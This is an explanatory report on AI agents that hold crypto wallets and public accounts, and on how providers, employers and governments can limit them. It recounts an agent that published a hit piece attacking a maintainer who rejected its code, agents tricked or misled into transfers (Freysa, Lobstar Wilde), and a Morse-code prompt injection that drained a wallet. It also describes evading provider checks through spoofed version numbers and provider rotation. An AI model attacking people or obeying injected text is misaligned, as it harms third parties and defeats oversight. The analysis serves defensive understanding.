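Much of the evidence in this section exists because the weights were public. Thangarajah and colleagues could compare models before and after fine-tuning, put the same model in several scaffolds, and publish their own version for others to check. Shibaev and colleagues could show that other people's fine-tunes were narrower than their scores made them appear. API customers can test a closed model's answers, but they generally can't retrain it freely or examine its weights, and the provider may replace the model during a study.

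Instead of releasing its weights to everyone, a developer could give selected researchers private access, which would support some of the same research. But the developer would then choose who studies its model, and it might leave out researchers who expect to find problems. Open release lets researchers do more, and it adds little risk when the model can do little harm. Private access looks better for a model that is good at attacking computers, because the developer can't take back published weights if the research turns up something alarming.

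Open weights also make people less dependent on a few companies. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines. A business whose agent works well doesn't have to worry that a provider will raise its prices, retire the model or restrict the software it may run in, as Anthropic did with OpenClaw. These benefits exist because a developer can't take the weights back, which also prevents it from correcting its mistakes. Some of the benefits would be lost if it could recall the weights. Outsiders also remain partly dependent, because they can adapt V4.1-Flash for years but hardly any of them could train its successor. For that they still rely on DeepSeek or one of a handful of similar companies.

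## What happened when agents were given money and public accounts?

A model, open or closed, can't spend money or post in public until somebody gives it an account. Outsiders have been giving models such accounts since at least 2024. An agent's payments and posts affect the people who receive or read them, as well as its owner.

### How an agent holds a wallet

Most of the agents in the best-known cases held cryptocurrency. Opening a bank account requires a legal name and documents, but anyone can create a crypto wallet by having a program pick a very large random number.

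This number is the private key, k. The program uses it to derive a public key, K, and then an address to which other people can send funds. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from K to k. To make a payment, the wallet software writes a message m with the recipient, the amount and other details, and computes a signature s = Sign(k, m). The computers that maintain the shared ledger record the transfer after checking that Verify(K, m, s) is true and that the address has enough money.

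These checks don't cover who asked for the payment or why, so a transfer that an agent makes by mistake is as valid as any other. It is also final, because no bank can cancel it and only the recipient's key can sign a payment returning the money. The companies behind some dollar-linked tokens can freeze them, but many tokens have no such company.

As with email, the model only writes a tool call, such as one to send 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana network) to an address, and other software produces the signature. The owner decides where that software keeps the key. A file on the agent's machine is the simplest place and the riskiest, because an agent with a shell can read the file and might give the key to a stranger. A separate signing service is safer because it holds the key and rejects any request from the agent that breaks the owner's rules. A smart contract, a program that runs on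 the ledger, can enforce similar rules. The owner can also require a second key for large payments and keep it on their own phone, so they can veto those payments.

The rules usually cap the amount per payment or per day, or list permitted recipients. With a daily cap, the loss is at most about the cap times the number of days before the owner notices trouble. At $200 a day, an agent holding $50,000 could lose about $400 over a weekend. The signing software has to enforce the cap, because the model may ignore a limit in its instruction file.

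### How an agent runs a social media account

Posting works in much the same way. *Security roundup March 25*, a newsletter from the security company Zellic, describes an agent framework in which the model returns an action and the text to post, and a function then publishes the text. If the output also names an attachment, the function reads the file from disk or fetches it from the web, and uploads it too.

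Strangers' messages to a public account go into the agent's prompt, which exposes the agent to prompt injection. If the agent also has a wallet, an attacker can try to influence its payments. Some agents can post without a special function for it. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw*, note that OpenClaw can work through browser sessions in which the owner is already logged in. The website is then likely to treat the agent's actions as the owner's.

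### Truth Terminal and Freysa

Truth Terminal was the first agent to become famous for its money. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, fine-tuned an open-weight Llama model and gave it an account on X. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, an unknown person created a token called GOAT, named after a joke religion the account had been posting about, and Truth Terminal promoted it. By mid-November GOAT's total market value was more than $1 billion.

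The agent was less independent than this suggests. Ayrey has said that he reviewed its posts before they went out, and he controlled the wallet. The model wrote posts that promoted the token, as celebrities had done with other tokens for years, but a person created it and enthusiastic buyers pushed up its price.

In Freysa, a contest launched on 22 November 2024, the makers gave a model a pool of money and told it never to transfer any. People paid to send it messages, most of each fee went into the pool, and whoever persuaded the model to make a transfer would win the whole pool. The fee began at about $10 and rose with each message to around $450. After 481 failed attempts, someone won 13.19 ETH (Ethereum's currency), then worth about $47,000. The winner told the model that its function for approving transfers was meant for incoming money, then offered a $100 donation. The model called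 the function, and the software paid out the pool.

Freysa had almost no autonomy, since it could only reply and choose whether to approve or reject. But the contest shows why a single refusal is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when strangers can contact it. If each message succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n messages is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 1 in 482, that chance is 63% after 482 messages and 87% after 1,000. The attempts weren't independent, because participants could read and learn from one another's messages, which made the agent more vulnerable. Charging for each message slowed people down, but most public accounts reply for free.

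### Losses from agents with wallets

AIXBT was a trading agent with a popular account on X. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, an attacker reportedly got into its control dashboard at 2 a.m. UTC on 18 March 2025 and queued two fraudulent prompts, and the agent sent 55.5 ETH, about $106,200. Its maintainer blamed unauthorised access and denied that anyone had tricked the AI. But according to Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K*, the agent's own account said it "got baited into sending 55.5 ETH to anon".

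The maintainer had a reason to protect the product's reputation, but the agent's statements are unreliable too, and one of them seems to have put the loss at only 30 ETH. If the maintainer is right, this was an ordinary break-in, and a thief with the same access could also have emptied a conventional trading program's wallet.

On 20 February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a wallet with $50,000 in SOL, its own X account, and the task of turning the money into $1 million. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that strangers then created a token named after it, LOBSTAR, and gave the agent 5% of the supply. Soon afterwards an X user wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. The agent, which had not been hacked, sent him all its LOBSTAR tokens.

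Reports valued the tokens at anywhere from $250,000 to $441,000. According to Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, the recipient could sell them for only about $40,000, because there were too few buyers. Stories about agents and new tokens generally overstate sums in this way. GOAT's billion dollars was also a market price multiplied by the number of tokens, and nobody could have sold them all at that price.

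Accounts of the cause differ. Finance Magnates reports that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens and sent about a thousand times as many, which would suggest a misplaced decimal point. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *AI agent Lobstar Wilde accidentally gifts $441K in memecoins to user* (2026) says that a crash erased the agent's record of its balance but left the wallet intact, so the agent mistook its entire holding for tokens it had just bought. The Bitcoin Street Journal is a weak source, but SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* also mentions session resets. The memory explanation fits better, because a decimal error would have matched the agent's whole balance only by coincidence. Either way, a cap on tokens per transfer would have prevented the loss.

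OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an AI-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor, reports a third case, in which the attacker used only a public post on X. The post, a prompt in Morse code, led Grok, the chatbot built into X, and Bankrbot, an agent that handles crypto transactions, to transfer 3 billion DRB tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. A filter that looks for suspicious English might well miss Morse code, which a capable model can read. The connection between the agents also created danger, because a chatbot that merely repeats a stranger's words does little harm until another program treats its output as a payment instruction.

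### Payment tools built for agents

These agents used improvised wallets, but ready-made payment tools have become common. Stein counted 47 public MCP servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency. This trend worries regulators because cryptocurrency payments have less oversight and fewer ways to reverse a mistake. Public agent tools of all kinds grew 36-fold over the same period, so the 34-fold rise in payment servers seems to be part of that general growth.

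Companies have also designed payment systems for agents. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, introduced one called x402 in May 2025. When an agent requests a paid web page or service, the server replies with a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs a payment, the agent resends the request with the signed payment attached, and the server delivers the page or service. This lets an agent buy from a seller for the first time without opening an account.

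Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced that September, focuses on proving what the owner agreed to. The owner signs a digital mandate, which might allow the agent to buy running shoes for up to $120. A merchant or bank can later compare the purchase with the mandate. The protocol also works with payment cards, whose holders can dispute a charge. These protections would have helped in a case like Lobstar Wilde's if the owner had signed a sensible mandate.

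Stein's counts can't show how much money agents spend. Crypto payments are public, so anyone can add them up, but a high total may include payments people made to themselves to make a service or token look popular.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 with the tagline "A Social Network for AI Agents". Agents registered for an API key and used it to post. Many ran on OpenClaw, whose heartbeat prompted them every few hours to read the site and perhaps post. Within days, screenshots circulated showing agents discussing their consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and denouncing humanity.

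By the end of January, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents. The security company Wiz found the site's database open to the public and counted about 17,000 human owners in it, or one for every 88 agents. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* adds that anyone could register millions of agents with a simple loop, and that the site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI. A few people with scripts could therefore account for most of the registrations, and a typical owner may have had far fewer than 88 agents.

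Most registered agents may never have written anything. The site claimed 2.45 million agents by 9 February, according to *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026). *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) used a later and larger collection, covering about 93% of all posts and 79% of comments, and found 175,036 distinct agents, equal to about 7% of the number registered by 9 February. In the sample for *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*, 58% of the posts were spam for creating tokens.

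In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use the timing of posts to estimate how much of the rest people wrote. An agent that wakes on a timer should post at regular intervals, while one that a person prompts by hand will post irregularly. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an author's posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 4.5 and 3.5 hours give 0.09, while gaps of 0.5, 1, 12 and 2.5 hours, which have the same mean, give 1.17.

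| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of 9,838 authors |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

The table counts authors, and only those with at least five posts, so it doesn't show that people wrote 55% of the posts. An author classed as human-influenced may be an agent that wrote every word after its owner told it to post something. The method could also class a person's writing as autonomous if a simple script posted it every four hours.

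Li's main check on the method was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents in again. But Li says in one place that the human-influenced accounts came back first and in another that the agents on timers did, so the shutdown gives the method little support. The evidence on the famous posts is somewhat better. Li traced six viral themes and found none that began with an account whose timing was clearly regular. The first post about Crustafarianism came from an author with irregular timing.

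Some of the activity was plain manipulation. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all on 5 February. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds.

The worst security failure came from Moltbook's code, not from anything the agents did. The site's founder said that AI had written all of it. Wiz found a database key in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Because an access rule was missing, the key gave access to the whole database, including 1.5 million agent login tokens and private messages, some of which contained OpenAI keys. Wiz could also edit existing posts, so an attacker could have put instructions into a popular post for thousands of agents to read, some of them connected to their owners' email and files. Moltbook's team fixed the holes within hours. On 10 March Meta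 said it had agreed to buy the site, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026).

### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. The project had received so many poor AI-written contributions that it began to require a human who could show they understood any new code, according to Shambaugh, quoted in Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026). In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh rejected it under this rule. The agent then researched him, published a 1,100-word blog post attacking him as prejudiced, and linked to it in the discussion of its rejected code.

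The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's own blog, The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's statement. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, schedule its own work, and blog about it often. When the agent reported comments from other people, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. However, one clause in the statement says the operator did tell the agent what to say, probably because a "not" is missing.

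The operator also published the agent's personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down if it was right, but also one not to be an asshole. The file contained no jailbreak and no instruction to harm anyone. The agent may have written some of the lines itself, because OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" had appeared.

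Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it or prompted it in a chat. His best evidence is the agent's GitHub record, which shows activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours in, according to The Shamblog. This makes it unlikely that a person was typing everything, but the operator could have sent one angry instruction at any point, and nobody outside has seen the message logs. The agent later apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't look like trolling.

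As a precaution, the operator ran the agent on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, so it couldn't leak the operator's data. This didn't protect Shambaugh, because an agent that can publish to the web can harm people outside its sandbox. The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack.

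### Which harms needed autonomy?

These cases differ in whether someone could have done the same harm without a language model, and in whether requiring a person to approve each payment or post would have stopped it.

| Case | Possible without a model? | Would approval have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal's promotion of GOAT | Yes | No, Ayrey already reviewed posts |
| Freysa's payout | No, persuading the model was the contest | Yes |
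| AIXBT theft | Yes, if the maintainer is right | Probably, unless the thief could approve it too |
| Lobstar Wilde's transfer | A software bug could do the same | Yes |
| Grok and Bankrbot transfer | Not by this method | Yes |
| Moltbook's exposed database | Yes | No |
| MJ Rathbun's attack | Yes, but it would have taken a person's time | Only if the operator had objected |

Truth Terminal was a case of speculation and the Moltbook breach a case of careless security, both old problems that happened to involve AI. AIXBT probably belongs with them. Freysa and the Grok transfer depended on a weakness of language models, but an attacker started both, and the agents needed only enough autonomy to make a payment without human approval.

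In the remaining two cases, Lobstar Wilde and MJ Rathbun, the agent seems to have made the harmful choice itself. Neither agent needed unusual ability, since models could write an angry article or a transfer request long before 2026. Lobstar Wilde's owner had given it a wallet without an effective limit, and MJ Rathbun's had given it a blog and a standing instruction not to ask. A developer could test beforehand whether its model gives money to strangers with sad stories or attacks people who reject its work, but would have found it much harder to anticipate an agent that strangers had made rich and that had then lost track of its balance.

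All of these cases are known because something strange or expensive happened. Nobody has counted the agents that made a thousand small payments without trouble, so the cases can't show how often an agent with a wallet goes wrong. The companies that run signing services could make a better estimate, since they have records of which payments agents requested, which were blocked by the services' rules, and which owners later complained about.

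## Who can limit an agent that someone else built?

A signing service can refuse a payment regardless of the model's output. Most agents also depend on other organisations that can deny them access, such as the employer that owns the computer or the website where the agent tries to open an account. If the model is closed, the company that serves it can limit the agent most broadly, because every step the agent takes requires a request to that company.

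### What the provider can see

When the shop owner's agent chases suppliers about an order, the provider receives the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier searches with each request. The provider's computers also generate every tool call, so they handle the text of an email to a supplier before the scaffold does.

The provider can't see what happens next on the shop's computer. A function called send_mail might send the message, save it as a draft or, on a programmer's test machine, do nothing. The provider's only evidence is the scaffold's report. If the email offends a supplier and the shop loses a discount, the provider learns of it only if somebody mentions it to the agent.

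The provider may not know whose agent it is, either. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) lists the many routes from an agent to a model. Cloud platforms such as Amazon Bedrock resell access, aggregators such as OpenRouter offer hundreds of models through one API, and relays forward requests from their own web addresses. Requests from thousands of unrelated agents may therefore reach the provider under one customer's name. Most agents also let the owner switch routes by changing one setting. Some organisations have zero-retention agreements with the provider, which protect confidential work but make it harder to reconstruct what an agent did over a week.

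### The provider's levers

Identity checks make it harder for a banned customer to return under a new name, or to spread one agent's work over many accounts. In October 2026 Anthropic lifted the five-hour usage limit on its $200 monthly plan, but newer accounts keep the limit until they complete verification. Anthropic said this condition was meant to prevent fraud and abuse, according to Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026). A verified customer can still build a harmful agent, and verification misses people who use an agent through someone else's account. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* requires companies that offer its coding agent, Claude Code, inside their own products to have each user sign in separately. But when a company builds its own agent, all its users' requests arrive under the company's API key.

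Terms of use can prohibit uses that no filter would recognise. Anthropic's commercial terms, for example, forbid customers to build competing products with Claude, but a request to fix some code looks much the same whoever sends it. Staff at xAI, a rival developer, used Claude through the programming tool Cursor until they lost access in January 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*. Terms mostly influence customers with something to lose, so a company with thousands of users has much more reason to obey them than someone running an agent anonymously.

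Prices and rate limits restrict how much an agent does, whatever it is doing. Because the scaffold sends the whole context again at every step, a run of n steps with an average context of c tokens costs roughly

n × c × p

where p is the price per input token. At the $4 per million tokens that OpenClaw's *Anthropic* documentation page lists for Claude Opus 5.5, a run of 100 steps with an average context of 100,000 tokens costs about $40, before counting the model's output. With prompt caching, the provider keeps its processed copy of the earlier context and charges only $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it. The same run then costs little more than $2.

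Since October 2026, Anthropic has given subscribers to its $100 plan $100 a month to spend on the API. This would pay for two or three such runs without caching and up to fifty with it. When the credit runs out, requests stop unless the customer has bought more, according to Anthropic's *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. A limit like this helps against spam and agents that people have forgotten to turn off. It does not prevent harm that takes a single tool call, such as the transfer in which Lobstar Wilde gave away all its tokens.

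Automatic classifiers, programs that score requests and replies for signs of misuse, can pick out a single dangerous request. But because most use is harmless, even an accurate classifier can flag more harmless sessions than harmful ones. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of harmful sessions while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In a million sessions, it flags 90 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. If the provider closed every flagged account, over 99% of the people it cut off would have done nothing wrong.

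A milder response reduces the harm from these mistakes. When Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 declines a request for cybersecurity reasons, Anthropic can have the older Sonnet 5 answer instead, at the same price. OpenClaw turns this on for owners who connect directly with an API key, so a security researcher flagged by mistake still gets help. Classifiers are still weak at detecting a project that someone splits into harmless-looking requests, especially if the requests go to several companies, as MJ Rathbun's did.

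A provider can also train the model to refuse harmful requests, or to ask before doing something irreversible. This training stays with the model in scaffolds the provider doesn't know about, and it works without anyone monitoring the agent. But refusals that hold in chat often fail when the model runs as an agent, and asking first helps only if someone answers properly, whereas MJ Rathbun's operator told the agent to stop asking.

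A provider can require approval before anyone uses a model's most dangerous abilities. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full version. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. In *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI described plans to give more users access with less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

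Requiring approval works for abilities that relatively few people need, such as finding exploitable flaws in software. It works badly for ordinary abilities such as sending email, which is useful to honest users and fraudsters alike, because OpenAI couldn't vet everyone who wants an agent to do it. Vetting users also doesn't guarantee that their agents are safe, since an approved researcher may still run a badly built scaffold or have a password stolen.

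The provider's last resort is to cut off a customer. In June 2025, Anthropic gave Windsurf, a coding tool, less than a week's notice before ending nearly all its direct access to the Claude 3 models. Windsurf withdrew those models from its free users, asked others to supply their own API keys, and promoted Google's Gemini. It regained direct access for paying users a few weeks later. That August, Anthropic also revoked OpenAI's API access, according to VentureBeat.

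OpenAI has planned a slower withdrawal from Cursor, which was bought in 2026 by SpaceX, the owner of the competing Grok models. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026), OpenAI proposed ending Cursor's access to its models on 12 November. Eleven weeks' notice gives Cursor's customers time to change models, which is fair in a commercial dispute, but it would be far too long if an operator's agent were causing harm. In either case, the operator would still have the scaffold and could connect it to another company's model.

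### How the OpenClaw dispute began

Anthropic sells Claude by the token through its API and by subscription for a flat monthly fee, which ranged from about $20 to $200 in 2026. Subscriptions also cover Claude Code, and they have usage limits that reset every five hours and every week. A subscriber signs in to Claude Code once, and the program receives a login credential to send with each request. Makers of other scaffolds worked out how to use the same credential, which let their customers run agents at the flat rate.

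In January 2026 Anthropic began blocking third-party tools that disguised their requests as coming from Claude Code. The best known was OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said that outside scaffolds caused bugs and usage patterns the company couldn't diagnose, and that users tended to blame the model when something went wrong. Abuse filters also automatically banned some accounts by mistake, and Anthropic had to reinstate them.

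OpenCode's makers responded at once with a $200 monthly plan of their own, which reportedly used a business connection to the API. They also announced they were working with OpenAI so that Codex subscribers could use their plans inside OpenCode.

Anthropic then changed its documentation in February to say that using a subscription login "in any other product, tool, or service" would break the terms, but after an outcry it said that nothing was changing, according to Engineer's Codex's *Anthropic's Confusing Claude Subscription Policy, Explained*. For a few weeks, subscribers could reasonably disagree about whether the rules allowed OpenClaw.

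### The April block

On Friday 3 April, Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, announced that subscriptions would stop covering third-party tools at noon Pacific time the next day. The rule applied first to OpenClaw and would extend to all outside scaffolds. Owners could still run Claude in them but had to pay by usage, through the API or as extra usage on top of their plan. Anthropic offered each subscriber a one-time credit worth a month's fee, discounts of up to 30% on prepaid usage, and refunds for those who wanted to leave.

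Anthropic gave cost and capacity as its reasons. "Our subscriptions weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools," Cherny wrote, adding that the company was prioritizing customers of its own products and API. The email to customers mentioned "an outsized strain on our systems", according to TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026). When critics accused Anthropic of hostility to open source, Cherny replied that the decision was "more about engineering constraints", as The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy charging extra* (2026) reports.

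Estimates of the strain vary widely. The Next Web (2026) reported that one OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of computing at API prices. A month at that rate would come to at least $30,000, or 150 times the price of the most expensive plan. Few subscribers can have used that much, because the plans limited weekly use. A user quoted by VentureBeat put a month of heavy Claude Code use at more than $1,000 at API prices, and techAU expected the change to raise heavy users' bills to hundreds of dollars. API prices also aren't Anthropic's own costs. But even the lower figures are several times what most subscribers paid, so the complaint about cost is believable.

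Caching may explain part of the difference between Claude Code and other tools. If a scaffold changes the beginning of the context between steps, the provider can't reuse its processed copy and has to process the context again. Cherny himself contributed code to make OpenClaw's caching more efficient. This is some evidence that he cared about the engineering problem, since a company that only wanted to drive OpenClaw away had no reason to make it cheaper to run.

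Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, offered another explanation. "First they copy some popular features into their closed harness," he wrote, and then they lock out open source. In March Anthropic had let Claude operate a person's computer on instructions sent from their phone, much as OpenClaw does. Steinberger worked for OpenAI by then, so he wasn't a neutral critic. He and Dave Morin, an OpenClaw board member, had tried to talk Anthropic out of the decision and got it delayed by a week. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026), he also credited Cherny with softening the decision's impact.

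The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic may have been short of computing capacity and also preferred that its customers use its own agent.

### What users and Anthropic did next

Some owners started paying for usage. Others looked into running models on their own machines, according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026), and Steinberger shared workarounds. OpenClaw owners could also keep their agents and move to another company. OpenAI explicitly allows people to use a ChatGPT login in outside tools, according to OpenClaw.

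Nobody has published figures for how many people took each option. techAU reports that Steinberger claimed OpenClaw had a few million monthly users, but the number who relied on a Claude subscription is unknown. His claim is also hard to reconcile with Lin's later statement that deployment of such agents remained limited, unless most of those people used it at home.

Within six weeks Anthropic announced a partial reversal that would give subscribers a separate monthly credit to spend in outside tools such as OpenClaw. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reported that OpenAI was using the new limits to attract heavy users to Codex.

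Anthropic did not introduce that credit as planned. On 15 June it paused the change and stated in *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* that outside apps "still draw from your subscription limits". So by then, a little over ten weeks after the block, some outside tools were using the flat-rate plans again. According to OpenClaw's July documentation, Anthropic staff had told the project's maintainers that this use was allowed.

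The permission didn't cover every tool in the same way. On 6 July a programmer described signing in to Pi, the open-source coding agent, with a Claude subscription. Pi displayed a warning that Anthropic would bill the usage by the token, outside the plan's limits (Invidious Musings' *[PSA] Anthropic's Method to Losing Goodwill in a Few Easy Steps* (2026) reproduces the warning).

Part of the explanation may be how each tool connects. OpenClaw's main way to use a subscription is now to start the owner's installed copy of Claude Code, which handles the login. Anthropic prohibits outside developers from routing requests through their users' subscriptions, but lets a subscriber sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code. The traffic Anthropic receives this way comes from software it knows how to diagnose. OpenClaw still supplies the memory, the chat channels and the heartbeat, and controls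 which tool calls need approval, so the agent's reach and autonomy are much the same as before the dispute.

OpenClaw can also send requests directly, using a long-lived login and a Claude Code version number. If Anthropic rejects the version as too old, OpenClaw copies the newer number from the rejection message and tries again. A version number supplied by the client can't prove which program is running, so a provider that wants to exclude a scaffold has to detect it another way, such as by its pattern of use. Anthropic's published rules leave it unclear whether OpenClaw may send requests this way, but they allow the company to enforce them without notice.

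Anthropic repeatedly changed its rules on who could use a flat-rate plan over six months, and each change applied to every subscriber at once. No employer or government could have acted on so many agents so quickly. But blocking agents from the plan only made them more expensive to run. An OpenClaw agent that had an unrestricted shell on 3 April could still have it on 5 April if its owner paid more.

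### Employers

Employers control the computer, the company's accounts and the files on its network, which providers can't see. They can refuse an agent administrator rights, give it a mailbox that sends only within the company, or ban it, which most do by default, according to Lin.

A ban has limited effect if staff ignore it. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. The survey covered AI use in general, most of it probably in chatbots. A security vendor examined nearly 10,000 programmers' working environments and found at least one MCP server in 50.8% of them. Some of those servers were missing from the employers' inventories.

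Agents are also hard to recognise from their behaviour. A coding agent holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands, but so does an ordinary program that installs software. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a behavioural twin, the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI, and that behaviour alone can't separate the two. Their free detector for Windows therefore also checks which service a program connects to, which settings files are present, and what has run on the machine before. They tested it on one workstation with 12 artificial agents, 3 other AI programs and 9 harmless workloads, running each five times. Two simple rules based on behaviour alone flagged every twin, while the detector flagged none and found each agent in most of that agent's runs.

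The detector often misses agents that run only some of the time. In the tests, one scan in three detected such an agent. If scans run hourly and are independent, the chance that all eight scans in a working day miss it is (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. The detector can easily miss an agent that runs once for five minutes or one that uses an undeclared relay, and it would miss anything an employee runs on a computer at home.

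Canale and Soulis worry most about what agents leave behind, since an agent can write scripts and start servers that nobody has approved, some of which are agents too. If each of these produces r new ones a month on average, and the company finds and removes a share d of the total each month, the total grows whenever r is greater than d. With r at 0.3 and d at 0.1, it doubles in about four months. They say clearly that their model is not a measurement, but it does show why a single clear-out won't help for long if staff keep using the same agents.

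Their detector shows employees a notice they have to acknowledge, but doesn't block them. This may bring unapproved agents into the open without pushing people to hide them better. Employers could also offer an approved alternative. Lin describes OpenClaw Enterprise as combining sandboxes and detailed permissions with reviews by a language model, but in September 2026 it had not yet had its first full release, and organisations could use it only for internal pilots. An employer that owns the sandbox can stop a bad action without knowing why the model chose it.

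### Websites and payment firms

A website can refuse an agent an account, limit how often it posts, or require a person to confirm a purchase. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash couldn't register for email through a browser without human help. Such barriers are much less effective once an owner has signed in and handed the browser to the agent. The site can still look for inhuman speed or regularity, but it may miss a slow agent or mistake a quick customer for one.

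Websites also have their own reasons to exclude agents. FitzGerald reports that Meta blocked rival AI assistants from WhatsApp while offering its own there, and that both the Italian competition authority and the European Commission imposed interim measures against it. The regulators could act because the block was visible. A platform that has never admitted outside agents can keep them out while attracting less attention.

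Payment firms have better information about one kind of harm, unwanted payments. A card company sees the amount and the seller, and it can decline a purchase or hold it until the cardholder confirms it on a phone. It can do this without knowing whether an agent, a thief or the cardholder's child made the purchase. This protection doesn't cover payments that bypass these firms, such as cryptocurrency transfers that an agent signs itself.

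### Governments

Governments can impose duties on people who run agents, including those who host the model themselves. These duties are hard to enforce against individuals, so official action so far has mostly concerned organisations. In February 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology warned that badly configured OpenClaw agents could expose their owners to attacks and data leaks. It advised organisations to check whether their agents were reachable from the public internet and to tighten access controls, but it did not ban the software.

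Bloomberg reported in March that the Chinese authorities had also told state agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. The state was acting as an employer, which is far easier than policing the public. Meanwhile, major Chinese technology companies were launching their own versions, so the warnings evidently didn't suppress the product as a whole.

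The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, which includes work on agent security and identity. Its standards are voluntary, but they could give websites and payment firms a way to check who owns an agent and what the owner has authorised. A shop could then let an agent compare prices but not change the delivery address. At present, an agent using its owner's browser session usually gets all the owner's permissions.

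The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system professionally. For high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, a deployer must follow the system's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also report any serious incident it finds. Unlike the Act's compute threshold for people who modify models, these duties put some responsibility on the party that chooses the agent's permissions.

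The Act's duties for deployers leave large gaps. The definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so someone running a hobby agent at home has none of these duties, even if the agent harms strangers. Many business uses aren't high-risk under the Act. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). OpenClaw became popular within a few months, so the agents in use by then may be quite different from today's.

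### Should providers have tighter control?

The best argument for giving providers more control is that nobody else sees so many agents at once. An employer might notice one strange email from one agent, while a provider could find the same hidden instruction in the contexts of a thousand agents and block it for all of them the same day. FitzGerald, who favours agents built from interchangeable parts, concedes that they leave users with more of the responsibility for security. Many users can't secure an agent themselves. Someone who pastes an unknown command into a terminal because it's in a skill's setup instructions, for example, won't configure a sandbox well.

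The objection is that providers also sell agents. FitzGerald argues that a company that distributes an agent has an obvious incentive to favour its own and its partners' products, as Google did when it ranked rival shopping services lower in its search results, for which it was fined €2.4 billion. People would find bias harder to notice in an agent than in a page of results, because an agent often gives a single recommendation. They would also find the agent harder to leave as it learned their habits. OpenClaw avoids much of this lock-in by keeping its memory in local files.

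Privacy and oversight conflict here. FitzGerald points out that people who rotate between providers keep any one company from collecting a complete record of their lives. MJ Rathbun's operator also rotated between providers, which hid the agent's full record from all of them. Logs kept by the owner, which investigators could demand after an incident, would preserve more privacy than constant monitoring by a provider. But they would help only afterwards, and only if the owner had kept them.

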